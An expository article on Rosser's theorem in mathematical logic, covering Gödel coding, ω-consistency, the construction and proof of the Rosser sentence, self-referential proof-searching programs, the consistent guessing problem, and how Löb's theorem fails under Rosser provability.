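# Rosser's theorem: incompleteness from consistency alone, and what it means for agents that reason by proof

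## What Gödel proved and the assumption Rosser removed

Rosser's theorem is a result in mathematical logic about theories that contain a modest amount of arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check. If such a theory is consistent, meaning that it never proves both a sentence and its negation, then there is some sentence about the natural numbers that it can neither prove nor disprove. J. Barkley Rosser published the theorem in 1936. Kurt Gödel had proved almost the same thing five years earlier, and the result is usually called Gödel's, but he had to assume a property stronger than consistency. Rosser found a way to do without that assumption. The theorem also has a small place in work on programs that choose their actions by searching for proofs, though that work rests mainly on a different result, Löb's theorem.

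### Theories, proof codes and the diagonal lemma

A formal theory consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A computer can recognise the axioms and the correct uses of the rules, so it can check any purported proof. The standard theory of the natural numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. It has a few axioms for zero, the successor operation ("plus one"), addition and multiplication, as well as axioms for induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every number has it. PA has one induction axiom for each property that its language can express. There are infinitely many of these axioms, but a computer can still tell whether a given formula is one of them.

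Incompleteness arises even in theories much weaker than PA. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*, Robinson arithmetic, which has seven basic axioms and no induction, is enough. But a theory without multiplication can be complete. For example, Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition alone, proves or refutes every sentence in its language. From here on, T stands for any theory that contains basic arithmetic and whose proofs a computer can check.

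Gödel's central device turns statements about proofs into statements about numbers. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica And Related Systems* (Gödel, 1931) gives each basic symbol a number (1 for "0", 3 for the successor sign, 5 for "not") and codes a string of symbols as a product of prime powers with those numbers as exponents. The expression for the number one is the successor sign followed by "0", so its code is 2³ × 3¹ = 24. A proof is a string of formulas and gets a code in the same way. Every number factors into primes in only one way, so anyone can recover the proof from its code.

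Prf(n, φ) means "n is the code of a proof of φ in T". Checking a proof is mechanical, and basic arithmetic is strong enough to reproduce the result of any mechanical check. So for each particular number n, T proves Prf(n, φ) if it is true and refutes it if it is false. The provability predicate, □φ, is the formula "there is an n such that Prf(n, φ)". If φ has a proof, T proves □φ, because T proves Prf(n, φ) for the code n of that proof. If φ has no proof, T proves for each particular number that it does not code a proof of φ, but T may not prove the general statement that no number does.

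The remaining tool is the diagonal lemma. Take any formula A(x) with one free variable. The lemma provides a sentence D such that T proves

D ↔ A(code of D).

Apply it to the formula "x is the code of a sentence with no proof in T", and the result is the Gödel sentence G, for which T proves

G ↔ ¬□G.

The lemma shows only that T can prove G equivalent to the statement that G is unprovable in T. It doesn't show that the two mean the same thing, so the Stanford Encyclopedia entry advises caution about the common description of G as a sentence about its own unprovability. The proof below uses only the equivalence.

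### Consistency, ω-consistency and soundness

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. This is a weak requirement, but in ordinary logic a theory that fails it proves every sentence. A theory is *sound* if everything it proves about the natural numbers is true.

Gödel's own condition lies between these two. A theory is *ω-consistent* if it never proves, for any property P, that some number has P while also refuting P for each particular number 0, 1, 2 and so on. A theory that fails this condition is like a fairground owner who insists that a drum holds a winning ticket but concedes that each ticket drawn is not the winner. The draws would eventually contradict the owner if the drum held finitely many tickets, but they never do if the supply is endless.

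A theory is ω-inconsistent if it proves that some number has a property and also proves, of each particular number, that it lacks that property. These statements cannot all be true, so soundness implies ω-consistency. ω-consistency in turn implies consistency, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including those statements. Neither converse holds. A consistent theory that is not ω-consistent appears below. *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (Salehi 2022) traces the first printed proof that ω-consistency does not imply soundness to a 1955 review by the logician Georg Kreisel. The proof starts from an ω-consistent theory T and uses the diagonal lemma to get a sentence κ equivalent to "T + κ is not ω-consistent". If κ were true, T + κ would not be ω-consistent. But κ belongs to a class of sentences called Σ₃, and adding a true Σ₃ sentence to an ω-consistent theory always leaves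 it ω-consistent. So κ is false, which means that T + κ is ω-consistent but unsound, since κ is one of its axioms.

Gödel used the awkward notion of ω-consistency to avoid assuming soundness, the property that every provable formula is true. He first sketched the argument for sound systems, then promised to replace that assumption with a "purely formal and much weaker" one. ω-consistency depends only on which formulas have proofs, while soundness depends on truth, which Alfred Tarski later showed arithmetic cannot define for its own sentences. Salehi points out that Gödel was careful to show that ω-consistency is stronger than consistency but never showed why it is much weaker than soundness.

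### The two halves of Gödel's argument

Suppose first that T proves G. Then some number codes the proof, and T proves that it does, so T proves □G. But T also proves that G is equivalent to ¬□G, so it also proves ¬□G and is inconsistent. Therefore, if T is consistent, G has no proof in T, and this half of the argument needs no assumption stronger than consistency.

Now suppose that T proves not-G. By the same equivalence, T also proves □G, the statement that some number codes a proof of G. If T is consistent, it cannot prove G as well, so □G is false. No number codes a proof of G, and T proves this for each number separately: ¬Prf(0, G), ¬Prf(1, G), ¬Prf(2, G) and so on. T is therefore not ω-consistent, because it proves that some number codes a proof of G while also ruling out each particular number. Hence an ω-consistent T proves neither G nor not-G.

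Without ω-consistency, the second half of the proof fails, because it shows only that T has proved something false, which a consistent theory can do. Gödel noted that consistency alone still yields a property of numbers for which T can prove neither a counterexample nor that every number has the property. This does not establish that a sentence is undecided, because T might still prove that a counterexample exists without proving that any particular number is one.

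### A consistent theory that refutes its own Gödel sentence

Some consistent theories refute their own Gödel sentences, so even a more careful argument could not show that consistency alone rules this out. The simplest example relies on Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. Let Con(T) be the arithmetical sentence "no number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in T", which expresses the consistency of T. The second theorem states that if T is consistent and contains sufficient arithmetic (PA is more than enough), then T does not prove Con(T). The idea is to carry out the first half of the argument above inside T, which gives a proof in T of "if Con(T), then G". A proof of Con(T) in T would then yield a proof of G in T, which is impossible if T is consistent.

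Now add to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent, and call the result U:

U = PA + ¬Con(PA).

If PA is consistent, so is U. If the new axiom led to a contradiction, PA could refute it, and so prove Con(PA). By Gödel's second theorem, PA cannot do this if it is consistent.

Yet U refutes its own Gödel sentence. U proves that PA contains a proof of 0 = 1. Since U has all of PA's axioms, it also proves that every proof in PA is a proof in U. So U proves that U is inconsistent, and therefore that every sentence has a proof in U, including U's Gödel sentence. By the equivalence that defines the Gödel sentence, U then proves its negation. Gödel gave essentially this example in 1931, using a theory extended with the negation of its own Gödel sentence. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls such theories "self-hating" in the blog post *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*.

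U proves the false theorem that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Suppose we test every number from 0 to a billion, find that none codes such a proof, and derive each of these results in U. These results don't contradict the theorem, because it sets no upper limit on the number, which could be larger than any we tested. Testing up to a trillion doesn't change this, and no proof can combine the results for all numbers, because a proof is finite and can use only finitely many of them. If U instead proved that some number *below a billion* codes a proof of 0 = 1, a billion checks would refute that theorem. U would prove the refutation too, and would therefore be inconsistent.

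Logicians also describe the situation with non-standard models, which satisfy all the axioms of PA but contain, besides the ordinary numbers 0, 1, 2, ..., extra elements larger than all of them. In any model of U, one of these extra elements serves as the proof code, but it doesn't correspond to any proof that anyone could write down.

T proves that G is equivalent to Con(T), so T refutes G exactly when T proves its own inconsistency. On the last page of his 1931 paper, Gödel remarked that one could replace ω-consistency with the assumption that T does not prove its own inconsistency, and added that some consistent theories do prove theirs. Cheng (2020), in *On the depth of Gödel's incompleteness theorem*, cites work by Daniel Isaacson and gives the same condition in another form: the consistency of T + Con(T) is the weakest condition under which G is undecided. Salehi and Seraji (2016),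 in *On Constructivity and the Rosser Property*, describe this condition as much weaker than ω-consistency. It is still stronger than consistency, as U shows, so proving incompleteness from consistency alone requires a different sentence.

Gödel's proof is enough for PA itself, which mathematicians generally take to be sound. But it leaves open whether someone willing to add false axioms could extend PA to a consistent theory that proves or refutes every sentence. They might adopt U as a first step, since U already settles the one sentence that Gödel's argument would have shown to be undecided.

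### Rosser's five pages

Rosser came to the problem as a student of Alonzo Church at Princeton. According to Zach's *Kurt Gödel and Computability Theory*, Church's circle learned of Gödel's work from a talk by John von Neumann in the autumn of 1931 and began to study the paper at once. Church at first suspected that incompleteness depended on some peculiarity of Gödel's system and would not affect the new logic he was building. But Rosser and Stephen Kleene, another of Church's students, used Gödel's coding to show that Church's logic was inconsistent. Gödel lectured at Princeton from February to May 1934, with Church, Kleene and Rosser in the audience.

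The paper that followed, Rosser's *Extensions of some theorems of Gödel and Church* (1936), fills five pages of the first volume of the *Journal of Symbolic Logic* and opens with definitions. Rosser calls a logic "simply consistent" when it never proves both a formula and its negation, which is what consistency means in this report. An *Entscheidungsverfahren*, or decision procedure, is a general recursive function (in today's terms, one that a computer program can calculate) whose value is 0 when its input is the Gödel number of a provable formula and 1 otherwise.

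The paper first modifies Gödel's proofs so that both incompleteness theorems cover a much wider class of logics. Then, "by sacrificing some generality", it proves from simple consistency alone that undecidable propositions exist and that there is no Entscheidungsverfahren (decision procedure). The first of these results is now called Rosser's theorem. "Undecidable" has two senses here. A sentence is undecidable in a theory that neither proves nor refutes it, and a theory is undecidable if no program can sort its theorems from its non-theorems.

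The second result strengthens one that Church had published earlier that year in *An unsolvable problem of elementary number theory*. Like Gödel's argument, Church's relied on ω-consistency. Church worked with the λ-calculus, a notation for functions with rules for converting one expression into another, and proved that no program can decide, for every pair of expressions, whether the first converts into the second. In the paper's last paragraph, he extended this to formal theories. If A converts into B, a theory of modest strength proves it by exhibiting the steps. If A does not convert into B, the theory must not prove that it does, and Church assumed ω-consistency to guarantee this. A program that could decide which statements are theorems would then also decide convertibility, which is impossible. But a theory that is merely consistent might prove that some series of steps leads from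 A to B when none does, without specifying any, and Church's argument would then fail.

Rosser's wording leaves open exactly which logics the results cover. Three years later, in *An informal exposition of proofs of Gödel's theorems and Church's theorem*, Rosser (1939) conceded that nobody had yet set out the background assumptions in a form that an average reader could follow. In the modern statement, every consistent theory that contains Robinson arithmetic, and whose axioms a computer can recognise, leaves some sentence undecided. That covers U if PA is consistent. The proof replaces G with a sentence that compares proofs of itself with proofs of its negation, and this comparison supplies the missing bound.

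## How to prove Rosser's theorem, with sentences and with programs

The Gödel sentence G is equivalent to the statement that no number codes a proof of G. A consistent theory can get away with denying this falsely, because no finite search would expose the error. Rosser's sentence R limits the search. It comes from applying the diagonal lemma to a formula that compares proofs of a sentence with proofs of its negation, so that T proves

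R ↔ for every x, if Prf(x, R), then there is a z ≤ x with Prf(z, ¬R).

In words, R is equivalent to the statement that every proof of R comes with a proof of ¬R whose code is equal or smaller. T can express this because computing the code of ¬R from the code of R is a mechanical operation. Negating both sides gives

¬R ↔ there is an x with Prf(x, R) and no z ≤ x with Prf(z, ¬R).

So T can refute R by proving that R has a proof with no proof of ¬R at or before it. Informal accounts often compare the lengths of proofs instead of their codes. *Incompleteness Ex Machina* (Oberhoff, 2019) words the sentence as "For every proof of me there exists a shorter disproof". Either version works, because only finitely many candidate proofs come before a given proof.

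### The two halves of the proof

Suppose that T is consistent but proves R, and that the proof has code 1000. (Real codes are vastly larger, but the argument works for any finite code.) Since T is consistent, ¬R has no proof, so none of the numbers from 0 to 1000 codes one. Each of these facts can be checked by a finite computation, so T proves ¬Prf(0, ¬R), ¬Prf(1, ¬R) and so on up to ¬Prf(1000, ¬R). T also proves that every z ≤ 1000 is one of the numbers 0, 1, ..., 1000, so it proves that no z ≤ 1000 codes a proof of ¬R. Finally, T proves Prf(1000, R). Together these theorems imply that R has a proof with no proof of ¬R at or before it, which is equivalent to ¬R. T therefore proves both R and ¬R, which contradicts its consistency.

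Now suppose that T is consistent but proves ¬R, and that this proof has code 500. R has no proof, so T can check the numbers from 0 to 500 and prove that none of them codes a proof of R. It also proves Prf(500, ¬R). To prove R, T must show that any x that codes a proof of R has a proof of ¬R at or before it. There are two cases:

- If x is at most 500, T has already shown that x doesn't code a proof of R, so there is nothing to match.
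- If x is at least 500, the proof of ¬R with code 500 comes at or before x.

Every number falls under one of these cases, so T proves R and is again inconsistent. A consistent T therefore proves neither R nor ¬R.

Gödel's argument needed ω-consistency for the second half, because T would have had to combine infinitely many checks to reach a contradiction. With R, the proof of ¬R covers every number from 500 on, leaving only 501 checks.

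### Where the proof can break down

The bound "z ≤ x" is essential. Without it, we would have a sentence R′ that is provably equivalent to "if R′ has a proof, then ¬R′ has a proof". The theory U of the previous section, PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, proves R′. This is because U proves that every sentence has a proof in U, including ¬R′, and R′ follows. With the bound, this argument fails. U still proves that R and ¬R both have proofs, but the truth of R depends on which proof comes first, and U does not prove which one does.

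T must also prove the results of the finite checks. Our knowing that, for example, no number up to 1000 codes a proof of ¬R isn't enough, because the contradiction has to be between two theorems of T. This is why a computer must be able to check T's proofs. The theory whose axioms are all the true sentences of arithmetic is consistent and complete, and Rosser's theorem doesn't apply to it because no program can recognise its axioms. No formula of arithmetic can serve as Prf for this theory, so we can't write down R.

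T must also prove that every number is either at most 500 or at least 500. This requirement is the easiest to overlook because it is obvious for the ordinary numbers, but T's theorems have to hold in its non-standard models too. Suppose some model of T had an extra element e that was neither at most 500 nor at least 500. In that model, e could count as the code of a proof of R, with nothing at or below e counting as a proof of ¬R. R would then be false in the model, so T could not prove R, and the second half of the proof would fail. Robinson arithmetic rules this out because it proves the comparison for each particular number, even though it can't prove that any two numbers are comparable.

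Popescu and Traytel, in *Distilling the Requirements of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems with a Proof Assistant*, worked out which assumptions these requirements need. They used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs line by line, and left the logic and the theory largely unspecified so that each version of the theorem would use only the assumptions it needs. Rosser's version needs two facts about the ordering of the numbers, which Gödel's version doesn't use. The proof that R is unprovable requires that whenever T proves a property of each particular number, T also proves, for any given n, that the property holds of everything below n. The proof that ¬R is unprovable requires T to prove, for any given n, that everything is either one of finitely many particular numbers or above n. T also needs a formula that represents negation.

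The first half of the proof also requires more. To show that G is unprovable, Gödel needed only that T proves □G whenever it proves G. The corresponding argument for R requires reasoning about individual proofs and their codes. Popescu and Traytel conclude that Rosser's version improves on Gödel's for theories of arithmetic, which meet the extra requirements anyway, but that for logical systems in general it replaces one assumption with others. They also found that neither version needs the law of excluded middle, the principle that every statement is either true or false.

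Others have checked the theorem for specific theories. O'Connor's *Essential Incompleteness of Arithmetic Verified by Coq* (2005) gave the first computer-verified proof that every consistent extension of arithmetic is incomplete if a computer can recognise its axioms. Saitou and Noguchi's *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic* (2026) verified both of Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the proof checker Lean, working entirely within arithmetic, and derived Rosser's version from consistency alone.

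### Why R is true

If T is consistent, R has no proof in T. The statement "every proof of R comes with a proof of ¬R whose code is equal or smaller" is then true, because there are no proofs of R. So R is true, but T cannot prove it. Adding ¬R to T as an axiom gives another consistent but unsound theory, and adding R also gives a consistent theory.

If T contains enough arithmetic, it can reproduce this reasoning and prove "if Con(T), then R". T also proves that G and Con(T) are equivalent, but it may not prove "if R, then Con(T)". U is consistent but refutes Con(U), so if it proved "if R, then Con(U)" for its own Rosser sentence R, it would also refute R, and we have just seen that no consistent theory does that. In U, R is therefore weaker than Con(U), so U can refute Con(U) and still leave R undecided.

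### A program that looks for proofs about itself

The comparison of codes has a natural counterpart in programming, where it becomes the order in which a program comes across things. Oberhoff describes a program B that goes through all strings of symbols in order and checks whether each one is a proof in T about B itself:

- If the string proves "B never halts", B halts.
- If the string proves "B halts", B enters an infinite loop.

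Suppose that T is consistent. If T proves "B never halts", B eventually reaches the first proof of this sentence. By then it has found no proof of "B halts", because none exists, so it halts. T can reproduce this finite run and prove that B halts, which contradicts T's consistency. If T instead proves "B halts", B reaches the first such proof and enters its loop. If the loop is just an instruction that repeats itself, T can prove that it never ends, and therefore that B never halts, which again contradicts T's consistency. So T leaves the sentence "B never halts" undecided. The sentence is true, because B finds no proof of either kind and searches forever.

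A program that reacted only to proofs of "B never halts" would correspond to Gödel's sentence. If T proved that such a program halts, the program would keep running, and T would have a false theorem without any contradiction. B instead loops if it first finds a proof that it halts. T can then prove that B has entered the loop, which contradicts the theorem that B halts.

### The consistent guessing problem

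Another proof avoids building an undecided sentence. Scott Aaronson published it in 2011 in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, and a reader then pointed out that Kleene's 1967 textbook contains essentially the same argument. Aaronson already had a short proof that no theory is both sound and complete. It used the halting problem, which is to decide, for any given program, whether it eventually stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem. A sound and complete theory would let us solve it, because we could search the theory's proofs until we found one that settled whether the program stops, and then trust the result. But if the theory is only consistent, the result may be false. Aaronson wanted a task for which such false results would do no harm.

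He called it the consistent guessing problem. The input is a program M, which may accept, reject or run forever. A solver has to do the following:

- accept if M accepts;
- reject if M rejects;
- give either answer if M runs forever, but always give one.

No program can solve this problem. Suppose a program P did. We could then write a program Q that takes the description of a program M as input, uses P to guess what M does when run on its own description, and gives the opposite answer. Q always halts, because P does, so Q must either accept or reject its own description. If Q accepts, then P must guess "accept", since P is always right about programs that halt, and so Q rejects. If Q rejects, then P must guess "reject", and so Q accepts. Both cases are impossible, so P doesn't exist.

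A complete and consistent theory T would give us such a program. Given M, we search through all of T's proofs for a proof or a disproof of "M accepts", and accept or reject accordingly. The search ends because T is complete. If M accepts, T can prove this by reproducing the run, so a consistent T contains no disproof. If M rejects, T can prove that too, so it contains no proof that M accepts. If M runs forever, T might prove the false sentence "M accepts", but in this case the program is allowed to give either answer. Since no program solves the problem, no theory of this kind is both complete and consistent.

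Let M be a program that searches for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA and accepts if it finds one. If PA is consistent, M runs forever, but U and all its extensions prove that M accepts. This would be a wrong answer to the halting problem, but the third rule allows it as a guess.

*Godel's Incompleteness Phenomenon* (2012) describes the same contrast with sets. The incompleteness of sound theories is equivalent to the existence of a set that a program can list but no program can decide, such as the set of programs that halt. The constructive form of Rosser's theorem is equivalent to the existence of two sets that programs can list but cannot separate. The programs that accept and the programs that reject form such a pair. Separating them means putting all of the first on one side and all of the second on the other, which a solver for consistent guessing would have to do. Kirst and Peters (2023) used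 this approach, which they credit to Kleene, in *Gödel's Theorem Without Tears* to give a machine-checked proof for Robinson arithmetic.

### Guessing is easier than solving the halting problem

No program can solve consistent guessing or the halting problem, but the halting problem is harder. Computability theorists compare such problems by asking what a program could do with an oracle, an imaginary device that supplies answers no program could compute. With a halting oracle, a program can solve consistent guessing. It checks whether M halts, runs M to get the answer if it does, and gives any answer if it doesn't. In the comments on his post, Aaronson asked whether an oracle for consistent guessing would also let a program solve the halting problem.

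*The consistent guessing problem is easier than the halting problem* (Taylor, 2024) shows that no program can solve the halting problem with every possible guessing oracle. There are many such oracles, because they can differ on programs that run forever. The proof begins by repeating Turing's argument to show that a program with a halting oracle can't decide whether programs that themselves use a halting oracle will halt.

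The main step is to show that if a program M halts with every guessing oracle it might consult, an ordinary search can confirm this. Taylor writes down axioms in propositional logic, with a variable for each answer the oracle might give and for each state M might reach. The axioms fix the oracle's answers about programs that halt, leave its other answers open, and describe how M moves from one state to the next. They prove "M halts" exactly when M halts with every guessing oracle. A program can search through the proofs, and a halting oracle can determine whether that search will succeed.

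Suppose that a single method turned any guessing oracle into a halting oracle. We could then rewrite every program that uses a halting oracle as one that uses a guessing oracle. An ordinary halting oracle could decide whether the rewritten program halts with all guessing oracles, and so whether the original program halts. But the first step showed that an ordinary halting oracle can't decide this for every such program.

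Andrew Drucker had already proved this result in the 2011 comments. After finding a gap in his first attempt, he derived it from a theorem that Carl Jockusch and Robert Soare published in 1972. His version is stronger, because it shows that for any yes-or-no problem that no program can solve, some guessing oracle doesn't make it solvable.

Another commenter pointed out that an oracle is strong enough for consistent guessing exactly when it is strong enough to produce a complete, consistent extension of PA. Producing such an extension is therefore strictly easier than solving the halting problem, but Rosser's theorem shows that no program can produce one.

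### Every consistent extension is incomplete

Rosser's proof shows that adding axioms to PA, even false ones, cannot make it both complete and consistent, as long as a program can list the axioms. Kurahashi and Visser (2026) give the full statement in *Extensional Independence*: from a program that lists the axioms of a consistent extension of PA, one can compute a sentence that the extension neither proves nor refutes. This sentence is always Π₁, a claim that every number has some mechanically checkable property.

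The computation writes out Prf for the extended theory and applies the diagonal lemma. It doesn't check whether the theory is consistent, and if the theory is inconsistent, the resulting sentence is useless.

Adding R or ¬R as an axiom doesn't make the theory complete. The new theory is consistent in either case, and it has a Rosser sentence of its own. A program could keep adding axioms in this way forever, but Rosser's theorem would also apply to the resulting theory, since a program lists its axioms. Complete and consistent extensions of PA do exist. We can define one by going through all sentences in a fixed order and adding each sentence that is consistent with PA and everything added so far. The theorem implies that no program can carry out this procedure.

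In one respect Rosser's result is weaker than Gödel's. If PA proves that φ and ψ are equivalent, then PA + φ and PA + ψ have the same theorems, so it would be natural for the method to give them equivalent undecided sentences. Gödel's method does this when the theories are sound, but Rosser's need not. The mathematician Joel Hamkins asked whether there is a formula ρ such that ρ(φ) is undecided in PA + φ whenever PA + φ is consistent, and ρ(φ) and ρ(ψ) are provably equivalent whenever φ and ψ are.

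Kurahashi and Visser prove that there is no such formula. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence A equivalent to ρ(A) and a sentence B equivalent to ¬ρ(B). PA + A proves ρ(A), but if PA + A were consistent, it would have to leave ρ(A) undecided. So PA refutes A, and therefore refutes ρ(A). By the same reasoning, PA refutes B, and therefore proves ρ(B). Since PA refutes both A and B, it proves that they are equivalent, so it should also prove that ρ(A) and ρ(B) are equivalent. But it refutes ρ(A) and proves ρ(B). The argument depends on sentences that PA refutes, and if we require the equivalence only when PA + φ is consistent, a suitable Π₁ formula does exist.

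## What happens to Löb's theorem under Rosser's definition of provability

The comparison inside Rosser's sentence can itself serve as a definition of provability. A sentence counts as provable if it has a proof and its negation has no proof with an equal or smaller code. In a consistent theory, the same sentences are provable under this definition and the ordinary one. But the theory can prove things about the new definition that it can't prove about the ordinary one, including a form of its own consistency, and Löb's theorem fails for the new definition.

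### The derivability conditions

The Gödel sentence is equivalent to its own unprovability. In 1952 Leon Henkin asked whether T proves a sentence H that is equivalent to its own provability, meaning that T proves H ↔ □H. The equivalence alone doesn't settle this, since it would hold if H were true and provable and also if H were false and unprovable. In 1955 Martin Löb showed that T proves every such sentence. He derived this from a more general result, now called Löb's theorem: if T proves "if φ is provable, then φ", then T proves φ.

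The proof uses only three facts about □, which logicians call the derivability conditions:

- **D1:** if T proves φ, then T proves □φ.
- **D2:** T proves □(φ → ψ) → (□φ → □ψ).
- **D3:** T proves □φ → □□φ.

D1 holds because T can check any particular proof. D2 holds because a proof of φ → ψ and a proof of φ together give a proof of ψ, and T can verify that this always works. D3 is D1 carried out inside T, which proves that if φ has a proof, then T can check that proof. Freund (2023), in *An Introduction to Mathematical Logic*, describes the verification of D3 for PA as fairly straightforward but laborious. According to Kurahashi (2019), in *A note on derivability conditions*, Gödel only sketched the proof of his second theorem, and David Hilbert and Paul Bernays were the first to write it out in full. D1 and D2 go back to them, while D3 is due to Löb. Suppose from now on that T contains PA,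 which is enough for all three conditions.

### Löb's theorem and Gödel's second theorem

Suppose that T proves □φ → φ. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence ψ for which T proves

ψ ↔ (□ψ → φ).

The proof then runs as follows:

1. T proves ψ → (□ψ → φ), so by D1 it proves □(ψ → (□ψ → φ)).
2. Two uses of D2 turn this into □ψ → (□□ψ → □φ).
3. By D3, T proves □ψ → □□ψ, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption T proves □φ → φ, so it proves □ψ → φ.
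5. This is the right-hand side of the equivalence, so T proves ψ, and by D1 it proves □ψ.
6. Steps 4 and 5 together give φ.

Gödel's second theorem follows directly from Löb's theorem. Con(T) is the sentence ¬□(0 = 1). If T proved Con(T), it would also prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, because an "if, then" statement with a false first part is true. By Löb's theorem, T would then prove 0 = 1, so a consistent T doesn't prove Con(T).

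### Proving consistency by changing the definition

Write □ᴿφ for Rosser provability:

□ᴿφ ↔ there is an x with Prf(x, φ) and no z ≤ x with Prf(z, ¬φ).

If T is consistent and proves φ, then ¬φ has no proof, so φ is Rosser-provable. Conversely, every Rosser-provable sentence has a proof. D1 also holds, because if φ has a proof with code n, T can prove that no number from 0 to n codes a proof of ¬φ.

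T refutes 0 = 1, say with a refutation whose code is 300. T can check that no number up to 300 codes a proof of 0 = 1. A proof with a larger code would come after the refutation, so it wouldn't count. T therefore proves ¬□ᴿ(0 = 1). Kurahashi (2019) points out in *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem* that PA alone can prove this, and the same holds for any sentence that T refutes.

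This doesn't contradict Gödel's second theorem, because ¬□ᴿ(0 = 1) is a different sentence from Con(T) and is much less informative. If someone found a proof of 0 = 1 in T whose code was a million, T would be inconsistent, but 0 = 1 would still not be Rosser-provable. The theory U = PA + ¬Con(PA) proves both that 0 = 1 has a proof in U and that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable in U. Freund remarks that Rosser provability was never a suitable basis for Hilbert's programme, which aimed to justify abstract mathematics by proving its consistency with elementary methods.

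Andrzej Mostowski gave a cruder example, in which a proof counts unless it is a proof of 0 = 1. T trivially proves that 0 = 1 has no proof that counts. D1 and D3 still hold, but D2 fails. If T were inconsistent, "if 0 = 0, then 0 = 1" and "0 = 0" would both have proofs that count, but 0 = 1 would not. T can't prove its own consistency, so it can't prove D2 for this definition.

Löb's theorem also fails for Rosser provability. T refutes □ᴿ(0 = 1), so it proves □ᴿ(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, but it doesn't prove 0 = 1. Henkin's question therefore gets a different answer, since every refutable sentence is equivalent to its own Rosser provability. If T refutes φ, it also refutes □ᴿφ, and so it proves φ ↔ □ᴿφ. Kurahashi notes in the slides *Rosser-type Henkin sentences and local reflection principles* (2014) that Georg Kreisel constructed a provability predicate with this kind of refutable sentence in 1953,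 but that Rosser's definition gives more natural examples.

### Which derivability condition fails

If □ᴿ satisfied both D2 and D3, the six steps above would prove Löb's theorem for it. So for a consistent T, at least one of the two must fail.

D2 and D3 could each fail because T can't rule out that it is inconsistent. If it were, every sentence would have both a proof and a refutation, and Rosser provability would depend on which came first. The proofs of φ → ψ and φ might come before their refutations, while the refutation of ψ came before its proof. Then φ → ψ and φ would be Rosser-provable but ψ would not, contrary to D2. φ might also be Rosser-provable while □ᴿφ was refuted before it was proved, contrary to D3.

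Whether either of these happens depends on how we order proofs. There are many ways to code them, and each gives its own Rosser predicate, by which we mean a formula □ᴿ defined as above. Kreisel and Gaisi Takeuti asked in 1974 whether such predicates satisfy D2. The answer turned out to vary:

- A method that David Guaspari and Robert Solovay published in 1979 yields Rosser predicates that satisfy neither D2 nor D3.
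- Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna, and also Arai (1990), in *Derivability Conditions on Rosser's Provability Predicates*, constructed Rosser predicates that satisfy D2.
- Arai also constructed one that satisfies D3.

Arai's predicate for D2 is built from an ordinary list of T's theorems. The construction follows this list until the sentences so far contradict each other in propositional logic. If that happens, it takes the sentences listed before the contradiction appeared and picks an assignment of "true" and "false" that makes them all true. It then lists the remaining sentences so that each one the assignment makes true comes before its negation. The Rosser-provable sentences are then exactly those the assignment makes true, and D2 holds because ψ is true under the assignment whenever φ → ψ and φ are. If no contradiction appears, Rosser provability agrees with ordinary provability,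 and D2 holds again. T can prove that D2 holds in each case without proving which case is the actual one. Since T is in fact consistent, the new list is the same as the old one.

The construction for D3 also waits for a contradiction, and then usually lists each sentence together with the statement that it is Rosser-provable. Kurahashi later constructed a Rosser predicate that satisfies D3 and a weaker form of D2: if T proves φ → ψ, then T proves □ᴿφ → □ᴿψ. For this predicate, T proves that 0 = 1 is not Rosser-provable, but for some sentence φ, T can't prove that φ and ¬φ are not both Rosser-provable. For a predicate that satisfies the full D2, T proves that these two forms of consistency are equivalent.

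These predicates all use orderings built for the purpose, and much less is known about natural ones. Montagna showed that for the Rosser predicate based on Gödel's own coding, T can't prove D2 as a single statement about all sentences. This leaves open whether T proves it for each pair of sentences separately.

Modal logic, which studies operators such as "necessarily" and "provably", can also describe the difference. Solovay proved that if T proves no false Σ₁ sentence (a claim that some number has a mechanically checkable property), then the general principles T can establish about ordinary provability are exactly those of a logic called GL, which has a version of Löb's theorem as an axiom. Kogure and Kurahashi (2022) report in *Arithmetical completeness theorems for monotonic modal logics* that there is a Rosser predicate satisfying D2 whose principles are exactly those of a different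 logic, KD. In place of Löb's axiom, KD has the axiom that no contradiction is provable.

### Comparing G and R

The derivability conditions explain why T proves that G is equivalent to Con(T). T proves "if G, then Con(T)" because if 0 = 1 had a proof in T, so would every sentence, including G, and G would then be false. T proves "if Con(T), then G" because if G had a proof, □G would have one by D3 and ¬□G would have one by D1 and D2, which would make T inconsistent. All of T's Gödel sentences are therefore equivalent to Con(T) and to each other.

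R is weaker, in PA as well as in U. PA proves "if Con(PA), then R" for its own Rosser sentence R, but it doesn't prove the converse. Suppose it did. Then R and Con(PA) would be equivalent in PA, and so would their negations. PA can carry out Rosser's proof within itself, so it proves "if Con(PA), then ¬R has no proof". Replacing R with Con(PA) gives "if Con(PA), then ¬Con(PA) has no proof", which is equivalent to

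□¬Con(PA) → ¬Con(PA).

By Löb's theorem, PA would prove ¬Con(PA), and therefore ¬R. But Rosser's theorem states that if PA is consistent, PA doesn't prove ¬R. So there are non-standard models of PA in which 0 = 1 has a proof but R is true, because a proof of ¬R comes before any proof of R.

Unlike Gödel sentences, two Rosser sentences for the same theory T need not be equivalent. Guaspari and Solovay showed that whether they are equivalent depends on how proofs are ordered. They found one proof predicate whose Rosser sentences are all equivalent and another for which some are not. With either predicate, the provable sentences are exactly T's theorems, and ordinary provability satisfies D1, D2 and D3.

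Blanck (2006), in *On Rosser sentences and proof predicates*, set out to write explicit formulas for both predicates. Each formula lists proofs in the usual order while keeping a record of Rosser sentences. If a proof of one of these sentences or of its negation appears, T is inconsistent, so every sentence has a proof and the remaining proofs can come in any order. To make all the Rosser sentences equivalent, the list puts each one's proof before its negation's, which makes them all false, or puts each one's proof after its negation's, which makes them all true. To get two that are not equivalent, the list uses opposite orders for them. This rearranging never happens if T is consistent, but it still affects what T can prove.

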